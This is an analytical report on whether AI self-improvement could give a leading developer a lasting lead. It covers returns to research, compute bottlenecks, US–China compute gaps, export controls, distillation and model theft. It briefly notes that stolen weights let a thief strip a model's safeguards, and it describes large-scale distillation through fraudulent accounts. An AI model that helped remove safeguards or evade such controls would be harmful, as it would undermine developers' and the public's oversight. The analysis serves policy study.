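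The threshold depends on the disputed value of r. It is 15 percent if r is 1, but about 8 percent if r is 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate, and the rough 9 percent gain would then be enough. But if AI has only doubled productivity, the gain is about 4 percent a point, which is too low in either case.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first ten points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last six raised that to four times. The gain would be about 4 percent a point early on and about 18 percent recently, which is above the threshold even though the average is still 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues do think the gain is rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. To settle this, developers would have to publish how they divide research spending between people,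 experiments and running AI, and how much each new model adds to productivity.

A loop that passes the threshold may later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the process that are easy to test, then has little left to improve in them. For example, if a piece of code uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, researchers can at most double its speed. Training also has many parts, and once the improved ones use almost no compute, improving them further hardly matters. The 52-fold gain in Anthropic's test may be such a spurt.

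### Data, judgment and training time

A lack of data could slow the loop. Chan and colleagues report that internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Developers have partly replaced it with problems whose answers a computer can check, so that a model can learn from its own attempts. This works well in mathematics and programming. In AI research, a system can also change some code, run it and see whether the result improved, but in biology it may have to wait for a slow and expensive experiment.

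AI could therefore become much better at improving AI without improving as much at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term. A leader with that kind of advantage would be far ahead in software and mathematics but perhaps only slightly ahead in designing medicines or running factories. Its lead would matter less to a rival that cared about medicine or manufacturing, unless an advance in AI research also led to systems that learn better from scarce data.

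A second possible limit on the speedup is work that AI cannot yet do, especially deciding what to study. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showing its models the work up to that point and asking for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then compared each proposal with the person's choice. The best model in November 2025 won 51 percent of the comparisons, and the best in April 2026 won 64 percent. This shows improvement from one model to the next, but it does not show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when they had made poor decisions.

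In another test, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

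Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if people always had to choose the direction, since most advances come from trying many small things. This is plausible, but the work left to people would limit the overall speedup (Amdahl's law), and r would describe full automation that never arrives. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

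Training time is the brake that fits the formula for r least well. A large training run can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines generation time as the time needed to complete one improvement loop. He shows that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is possible only if generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. A developer that needs at least three months per generation can complete at most four in a year, however much each generation improves on the last.

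Ord illustrates the point with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings fit within four years. Suppose instead that nobody can build a new generation of chips in less than six months. The first three doublings take as long as before, but every later one takes six months. Progress then stays at four times its starting pace.

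The same limit affects the tenfold calculation. Its ninth doubling takes about two weeks, much less than a training run. A developer could still make several doublings' worth of progress in a single run, or keep improving a model after its main training. Eth and Davidson also considered AI that shortens the training of its successors. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum, and he thinks an explosion would most likely take the form of growth that speeds up for a time without heading towards infinity.

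He also warns against reading too much into a rising growth rate. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 can continue in the same pattern forever without reaching infinity at any date, even though it looks like the start of a runaway process. A few years of data also can't show where a process will level off.

### Where it would stop

An explosion must end when software cannot get much better. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) after AI automates research. At the recent pace of about one order of magnitude a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress. The range is wide because nobody knows how far current software is from the best possible.

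The tenfold acceleration in Chan and colleagues' calculation requires less than three orders of magnitude of software improvement, well within the lower ceiling of six. With an r of 1.1, however, it requires about ten, so software could reach that ceiling first. If the ceiling is high, the formula gives implausibly fast progress. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, software would pass the sixth order of magnitude after about 19 months and the sixteenth less than three days later. No developer could train and test new systems at that speed, so the time needed for experiments and training would determine the pace long before that point.

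Ord therefore expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first people do the research, and capability grows at a steady percentage rate. As AI takes over, each trip around the loop becomes shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the loop cannot get any shorter, capability again grows at a steady percentage rate, but a much higher one. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

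To see how this sequence affects a lead, suppose capability doubles every six months until the leader automates its research, then every month for ten months, and then stops at a ceiling. The follower goes through the same stages six months later.

| Months since the leader automated | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 3 | 8 | 0.7 | 11 times |
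| 6 | 64 | 1 | 64 times |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 times |
| 13 | 1,024 | 128 | 8 times |
| 16 | 1,024 | 1,024 | None |

The leader's advantage grows only while it has automated its research and the follower has not. The advantage then holds steady while both run at the higher speed, and disappears after the leader reaches the ceiling. Faster doubling raises the peak advantage. If capability doubled about every two weeks, the same six-month lag would put the leader about 4,000 times ahead instead of 64. More doublings at the same rate would not raise the peak, but the follower would take longer to catch up. If the ceiling were 20 doublings away instead of ten, the leader would keep its 64-fold advantage for ten months longer.

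Whether followers can catch up depends on what limits AI progress. If the limit comes from the laws of physics or a shared technology, everyone can eventually reach the same level. But Ord points out that an intelligence explosion might stall earlier because of its training data, its basic design or some weakness in the AI that started it. Two developers could then stop at different levels. The leader might stay ahead permanently without improving further, or a follower with a better design might pass it.

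### A second loop

The follower in the table catches up because it has a self-improvement loop of its own. Chinese laboratories are building one. Zhipu plans "fully self-training" models, and a road map of September 2026 sets out five stages. These plans show intent, but not when the loop will work or how fast it will run. Estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that Chinese companies, like OpenAI, use most of their research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. If AI can automate that work at OpenAI, it should in principle be able to do so in China.

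The first loop could still be harmful even if there is a second. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. In the table, the follower has less than a tenth of the leader's capability for most of the first year, which might be long enough for the leader to decide the outcome.

The lag grows, however, only if the follower's loop runs more slowly than the leader's. If the follower in the table still automates in month 6 but needs two months for each doubling instead of one, it reaches the ceiling in month 26, 16 months after the leader, and the leader's advantage peaks at a factor of 256 instead of 64. If the follower can instead copy enough to double every three weeks, it reaches the ceiling in about month 13 and the lag shrinks to three months.

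## What computing power does to the lead

A shortage of chips is the most obvious reason a follower's loop would run more slowly than the leader's. Automated research needs compute to run both the AI researchers and the experiments that test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues list the compute for training the next model as a further possible bottleneck. A lab has to divide its chips among all these uses and serving paying customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve its products and the rest for research and training.

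A leading company would have plenty of automated researchers but could run few large experiments at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can already generate enough text to match the daily work of about 20 million researchers. A developer with a million H100s, the Nvidia chip normally used as the unit of AI compute, could do only dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Even if it used every chip for experiments of that size, hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would have to share each experiment. Smaller experiments need far less compute, so the benefit of having so many researchers depends heavily on how much they can learn from those.

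### Whether researchers can replace experiments

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can substitute for experimental compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. Adding researchers when σ is below 1 increases research output only up to a limit, which only more chips can raise.

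Suppose AI gives a company 100 times as many researchers but no extra chips for experiments. The table shows how its research output would change, assuming for illustration that labour and compute start with equal weight.

| σ | Output with 100 times the researchers | Output with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
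| 0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

If σ is above 1, a software-driven explosion requires only that r, the returns to research effort, also be above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed staff of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily compute and research labor can substitute for each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time. If the companies responded by greatly increasing compute per employee, compute and labor are probably good substitutes. They found that when wages rose by 10 percent relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee rose by about 26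 percent, which gives a σ of 2.58.

They then counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford instead of its raw compute, because frontier models had been growing and a test that was informative for GPT-2 might be of little use for GPT-4. Chips got cheaper, but frontier training runs grew so quickly that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. With this one change, σ came out at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

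Which of the two results is right therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the frontier. Whitfill and Wu see a case for each version. The data for raw compute are better, but if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have left σ about the same, and it didn't.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Both use only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption especially weakens the lower estimate, which depends on variation in the number of near-frontier experiments, because it makes that number the same for every company in every year.

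Better evidence would show how well small experiments predict full-size results. If researchers can extrapolate from runs a thousandth as large, they can do a thousand experiments with the compute that one full-size run needs. A fixed ability to extrapolate would not change σ, but AI that kept getting better at extrapolating could keep easing the compute bottleneck. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolation from very small runs already works, and they call the evidence on compute mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer economic model of the loop, leaves experimental compute to future research.

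### Gains that depend on scale

The history of language models offers some evidence on small experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the improvements they tested made training at this small scale only 7.9 times as efficient as with the LSTM, the design developers used before the transformer.

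They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The trend implies a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times if extended to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, which was well below what the largest models used. Measured in doublings, 88 percent of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Both changes bring bigger gains in larger training runs.

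This makes compute a stronger limit on recursive self-improvement. If much of the past progress came only because training runs kept growing, the estimates of r are too high for AI researchers working with fixed hardware.

Scale also affects how much a follower gains from a method it already knows. According to Gundlach and colleagues, new algorithms made training about 20 times as efficient at 10^16 calculations and 3,360 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10^22. On average, the gain grew about 2.3 times for every tenfold increase in compute. Methods available to both sides can therefore increase the advantage a leader gets from extra compute. If the leader trains with ten times the follower's compute and both use the same modern methods, matching the leader's model with LSTMs would take about 23 times as much compute as matching the follower's.

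A follower may also overlook such methods because they can look unimpressive in the small experiments it can run. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might even do worse at small scale and better at large scale. But they detected the transformer's growing advantage in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, tiny by current standards, by comparing how quickly each design improved. They already knew which design had won, though, while a follower would have to run that comparison on many candidates, most of them useless.

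The 3,360 figure is extrapolated from very small models and is sensitive to the slope measured for LSTMs. The study also stops at 2023, before models that reason at length appeared, so it does not show whether the newest methods depend on scale in the same way.

### Who has the chips

Epoch's estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents, are as follows.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent range |
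|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Among the leading American developers, the one with the most computing power has less than three times as much as the one with the least, and the order could easily change. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and SpaceX now rents some of its own to Anthropic and Google. An American developer that falls behind can therefore get more compute and catch up if investors will pay for it.

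The difference between the United States and China is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but that count omits smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate for smuggled compute of 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

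Individual Chinese developers are further behind in compute than the national shares suggest. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American advantage at 10 to 100 times.

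China's own chip production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce 880,000 H100 equivalents in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it working. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects memory to become less of a constraint after that, but expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

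### Export controls in late 2026

China's share therefore depends heavily on what it can buy, rent or smuggle, and American policy has moved in both directions. In January, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, relaxed its policy. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips to China, and BIS now considers each application separately. The change could matter a great deal if BIS approves large orders. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

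BIS has been stricter about Chinese companies operating abroad. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, even if the chips are going to another country. In November it also restricted rented compute, through new rules on remote use of advanced American chips (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*, 2026). According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the rules took effect on 19 November and also require companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain licences for such chips.

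Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. The effect of the November rules will depend on enforcement, which has been weak. A former OpenAI researcher claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China.

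### From chips to pace

Nobody knows exactly how much faster research goes with more compute. A simple assumption is that the pace grows with the square root of compute, so a developer with four times its rival's chips works twice as fast and covers in six months what the rival covers in a year. If neither copies the other and the leader's pace is steady, the rival falls another six months behind every year.

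| Comparison | Ratio of chips | Ratio of pace | Growth of the lag each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2 months |
| OpenAI and SpaceXAI | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5 months |
| United States and China | 7.2 | 2.7 | 7.5 months |
| American and Chinese developers, by Lin's range | 10 to 100 | 3.2 to 10 | 8 to 11 months |

This result assumes that pace grows with the square root of compute. If it grew with the fourth root, the United States would be only 1.6 times as fast as China, and if it grew in direct proportion, 7.2 times. The comparison should also count only the compute used for research. If American developers used half their chips for research and Chinese developers, with fewer customers, used 90 percent, the compute ratio would fall from 7.2 to 4, and under the square-root assumption the American pace would be twice the Chinese.

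Renting chips abroad makes a smaller difference. If Chinese companies rent a quarter of their compute abroad and the national figure leaves it out, the true ratio of American to Chinese compute is about 5.4, and the American pace is 2.3 times China's. If Chinese companies lost all the rented chips, the American pace would be 2.7 times China's.

The actual lag has not grown this fast. At 7.5 months a year, China would have fallen another two and a half years behind since 2022. But in September 2026 Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told CNA that American companies appeared to be several months ahead (*Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*). Either compute matters less than the square root implies, or Chinese developers have made up for much of their disadvantage in other ways.

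### Doing more with fewer chips

One reply is that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, its first reasoning model, although the figure for o1 is a guess. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese companies have relied on designs that use only part of the model for each word, and that DeepSeek developed a more efficient way for a model to refer back to earlier text. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, writes that China's habit of publishing models helps it innovate close to the frontier despite having much less compute, because other developers can build on those models.

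Epoch's newsletter concludes that such efficiency probably could not make up for having a tenth of the compute. Developers with few chips have more reason to try risky ideas that might save compute, because a failed training run costs them less than it costs a large company. But the large companies can run more experiments, pay more for researchers, and adopt the efficient methods that Chinese companies publish. If both sides halve the compute they need, the large companies still have a tenfold advantage. Some of DeepSeek's saving also came from following, since when it started on R1, it already knew from o1 that a reasoning model would work.

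A follower could cancel a 7.2-fold compute disadvantage by efficiency alone only if its software were 7.2 times as efficient as the leader's and it kept that software private. If software efficiency doubles every four and a half to six months, the follower would have to be 13 to 17 months ahead in software while behind overall. Efficiency can therefore explain part of China's performance, but copying must explain much of the rest unless compute matters less than it seems. Grunewald judged that Chinese researchers get a lot out of scarce hardware but that the constraints "do still bite".

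*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) is more optimistic about developers with small budgets. It argues that their models will eventually catch up as long as the whole field continues to share some progress in algorithms. But catching up takes longer if leaders keep most of their advances private, and in a race the length of that delay matters.

### A fast loop and a slow one

More chips help the leader whether or not researchers can replace experiments, because AI researchers also need chips to run on. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, once AI does all the research, a developer with seven times as many chips for both AI researchers and experiments gets seven times the research effort of a rival with equally good software, whatever σ is. This assumes that both developers are working towards training runs of the same size. The value of σ determines whether better software speeds up the loop for everyone.

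Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration takes nine doublings of software quality and about 17 months. If compute were instead the bottleneck, and growth in chip supply only offset the rising difficulty of ideas, every doubling would take the same four and a half months. The table compares these two cases for a leader that moves 2.7 times as fast as its follower at each level of software quality. Both start with equally good software, and neither copies the other.

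| Type of loop | Leader's time for nine doublings | Follower's time | Leader's advantage in software after 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 17 months | 46 months | About 180 times |
| Held to a steady pace by compute | 40 months | 109 months | About 5 times |

The fast loop gives the leader an enormous advantage before the follower can respond. The slow loop gives it a modest advantage at first, but by the end the follower is almost six years behind instead of two and a half. A shortage of experimental compute therefore makes a sudden victory less likely but makes a hardware advantage last longer.

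A slow loop could still speed up as the world makes more chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Under the square-root assumption, a tenfold increase in pace requires a hundred times as much compute, which would take five years if total compute grows at that rate. OpenAI's compute has grown faster, quadrupling in each of the past two years, but Epoch AI points out that the leading developers cannot keep increasing their share of the world's compute indefinitely.

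A compute-bound loop would also be easier for outsiders to see. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100 equivalents, or 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site. The estimate is based partly on satellite images and the site's cooling equipment. Governments could monitor a rival's data centres in the same way, but they would have much more trouble finding smuggled chips, and satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is serving customers or running experiments.

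The 109 months in the table are based on the ratio of chips staying the same for nine years. Epoch forecasts that China's own production will not change that ratio much before 2030, but large sales of H200s could change it much sooner. The leader could also extend its advantage by spending its extra income on more chips, as in RAND's reinvestment route. For a follower in a slow loop, getting more chips may be more urgent than automating research a few months earlier, because without them its automated researchers would have too few experiments to learn from.

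## How quickly a leader's advances reach its rivals

American developers have several times as much compute as Chinese ones, but Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If copying explains much of why the gap is so short, whether followers could keep up during an intelligence explosion depends on how they get the leader's advances now and whether they could still get them that way.

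### Measured lags

Most measurements compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so the comparison is also a rough guide to China's position.

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the leading closed models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

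The test favors followers. Because the scores are uncertain, it counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open model wins in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag rises to six months. The gap in points suggests a slightly longer lag. It averaged 8 points, or about seven months of progress, since Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year.

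Two government bodies have run their own tests. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five domains. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of hacking skills on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. One simulation required a 32-step attack on a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Zhipu released in June 2026.

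More recent figures come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka counts back from an open-weight model's release date to that of the first public closed model with the same score.

| Source | What it tested | Lag of the best open-weight model |
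|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five domains, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |
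| Raschka, December 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |

Both figures in the last row are for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. When its weights came out on 4 November, it matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A model's lag is shortest on the day it is released, which is one reason Raschka's figures are lower than Epoch's daily average.

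It is hard to tell whether followers are catching up. On AISI's hacking tests, the lag fell from six to ten months in 2025 to four to seven months in mid-2026, but on Epoch's general measure it rose from three months to four. AISI also warns against projecting its result forward. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, but two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen.

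### What the measurements miss

Followers may do better on benchmarks than in use. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to score worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Some of that difference may come from how the models are tested. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse.

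The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. On the index Raschka used, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compares the same two models on another Artificial Analysis index, where they score 65 and 47. Points on the two indexes are not comparable, but Kimi looks much further behind on the second, partly because Artificial Analysis had just added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

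Models with matching benchmark scores can also differ in usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although its benchmark scores were close to the frontier in January 2025. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. Judged by usefulness, followers gained more between 2025 and 2026 than the benchmark lags suggest.

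Epoch and Raschka both point out that none of these measurements covers models a developer keeps to itself. Recursive self-improvement makes this omission more serious, because the internal models are the ones that do the research.

### Turnover at the top

The leading companies' best models are much closer to one another than open-weight models are to the frontier. In Epoch's scores from May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored within about 4 points of each other, which is less than four months of progress at the recent pace.

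The top position also changes often. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models, including Claude 3 Opus, led between then and June 2026. Half of them held the lead for about seven weeks or less, and none held it for a hundred days.

Some of these changes were between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 then led for another 98, so the company was ahead for 194 days in a row. Epoch also counts any increase in score as a new leader, even when it is within the margin of error. Frequent turnover is good evidence that no company has yet made a lead last, but it is weak evidence about whether a country could, because every leading model was American.

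### Publication and hiring

Advances spread fastest through publication, since everyone can read a paper on the same day, but the leader decides what it publishes. The most open developers are currently followers such as Moonshot and Zhipu, so publication helps followers keep up with one another more than it gives them the leader's latest methods.

Even if a company stops publishing, its researchers can leave and take what they know to rivals. They cannot legally take code or data, but they will remember which approaches worked and, just as usefully, which ones failed after months of work.

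Meta's recent progress suggests that hiring researchers from rivals can help a company catch up. In April 2025 its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 on Epoch's index, a level that OpenAI had passed at least seven months earlier. That summer Meta spent heavily to hire researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its next major model, Muse Spark, scored 155 in April 2026, about two months after the first models to reach that level. Meta was also buying enormous amounts of compute, so hiring doesn't explain all of the improvement. But other companies with plenty of chips have caught up more slowly, and it is hard to explain by hardware alone how Meta cut its lag by five months in a year.

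Hiring works best between companies in the same country. An American researcher is much less likely to take a job in Beijing than at another company in San Francisco, which may partly explain why Meta could close its gap faster than Chinese developers have closed theirs.

### Distillation

Distillation is training a model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A follower writes a large number of questions, collects the teacher's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts. In the fullest form, the student learns from the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually see only the words, so a student learns less from each answer.

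The student learns how the teacher handles the kinds of problem it was asked about. Worked solutions are the most valuable outputs because they show the steps as well as the result, which is why developers now hide their models' full reasoning. The student does not get the teacher's weights, design, training data or code, and it learns little about skills the questions didn't require. The student must also already be a capable model. Distillation can replace much of the last stage of training, in which a developer trains a model to reason and follow instructions, but the follower still needs the compute to build the underlying model.

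Distillation does not teach a follower how to build the leader's next model. A follower that relies on it can approach the performance of the leader's public model, but must do its own research to surpass it. The follower also cannot start distilling a model until the leader gives customers access to it.

The developers of closed models say that rivals are distilling these models on a large scale. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek, and Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps to explain why such campaigns are difficult to spot among ordinary heavy users. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also campaigns for tighter export controls. Several leading Chinese developers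 deny that distillation explains their progress.

Claims about particular models are difficult to check. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, a security company, suggested that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Zhipu did not respond to Axios. The dates make the claim about Opus 4.8 doubtful. Anthropic released that model on 28 May and Axios published its story on 25 June, so Zhipu would have had less than four weeks to collect the answers, train on them and release the result. That might be enough time for some final tuning, but it was not enough to transfer Opus 4.8's full ability, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 less capable at hacking and AISI found it comparable to Opus 4.6.

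A current crackdown on distillation may show how much followers depend on it. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is having trouble with hidden reasoning. The trade publication guesses that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. New limits on rented chips would also lengthen the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November only two months behind, but Moonshot had probably gathered most of its training data before the stronger defences were in place.

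### What products reveal and what thieves could take

Rivals can also learn from a product without training on its outputs. Its launch proves that a capability is possible, and its price and speed offer clues about the model's size. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning models 130 days after their release. Whatever DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's outputs, it still had to work out for itself how to train a model to reason at length.

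Theft of the weights would transfer far more. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive. The thief would have the leader's current model at once, without having to distill it, which would cut the lag to almost nothing on the day of the theft. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards and run as many copies as its chips allowed.

The benefit of stealing a model's weights would fade unless the thief could build on them. Weights do not include the methods that produced them, so a thief without those methods would have to steal each new generation of the model or use the stolen one to rediscover the methods. Stolen research notes may explain an important method in a few pages, which are much easier to smuggle out than a terabyte of data, but the thief would then need time and compute to train a model with it.

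### The falling cost of a known capability

All these routes let a rival match a capability with fewer resources than it takes to reach it first. In December 2025, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimated that the training compute needed to match a known capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Estimates of general progress in AI software are much lower, at a factor of about three or four each year.

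The difference is large enough to explain much of the puzzle about Chinese developers. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the compute that the leader used for a model. If the compute needed to match that model falls fourfold a year, the follower has to wait 20 months. If it falls 16-fold, the wait is ten months, and if it falls 60-fold, less than seven. The measured lags are close to the two shorter waits. This match doesn't independently confirm the faster rates, because any estimate of the compute needed to catch up draws on the same low-compute follower models whose lag it would explain.

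The estimates differ because they measure different things. The first developer to reach a capability does not know the easiest way to get there, and often does it with a large general model that can do many other things. Later developers know the target and can build a smaller model. If they use distillation, which trains a model on the answers of another, the total for the new model leaves out the compute used to train the original. Suppose a leader uses 100 units of compute to train a model, and a follower uses 5 to get the same score by training on its answers. The compute needed for that score has fallen 20-fold, but the next advance at the frontier may take no less compute than before. Tuning to benchmarks also exaggerates the fall, because the follower may have matched the leader's score but not its ability.

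The 60-fold figure therefore describes how fast a follower can approach a level that another developer has already reached. It does not measure how fast the frontier advances, or show that a follower could overtake the leader at that rate.

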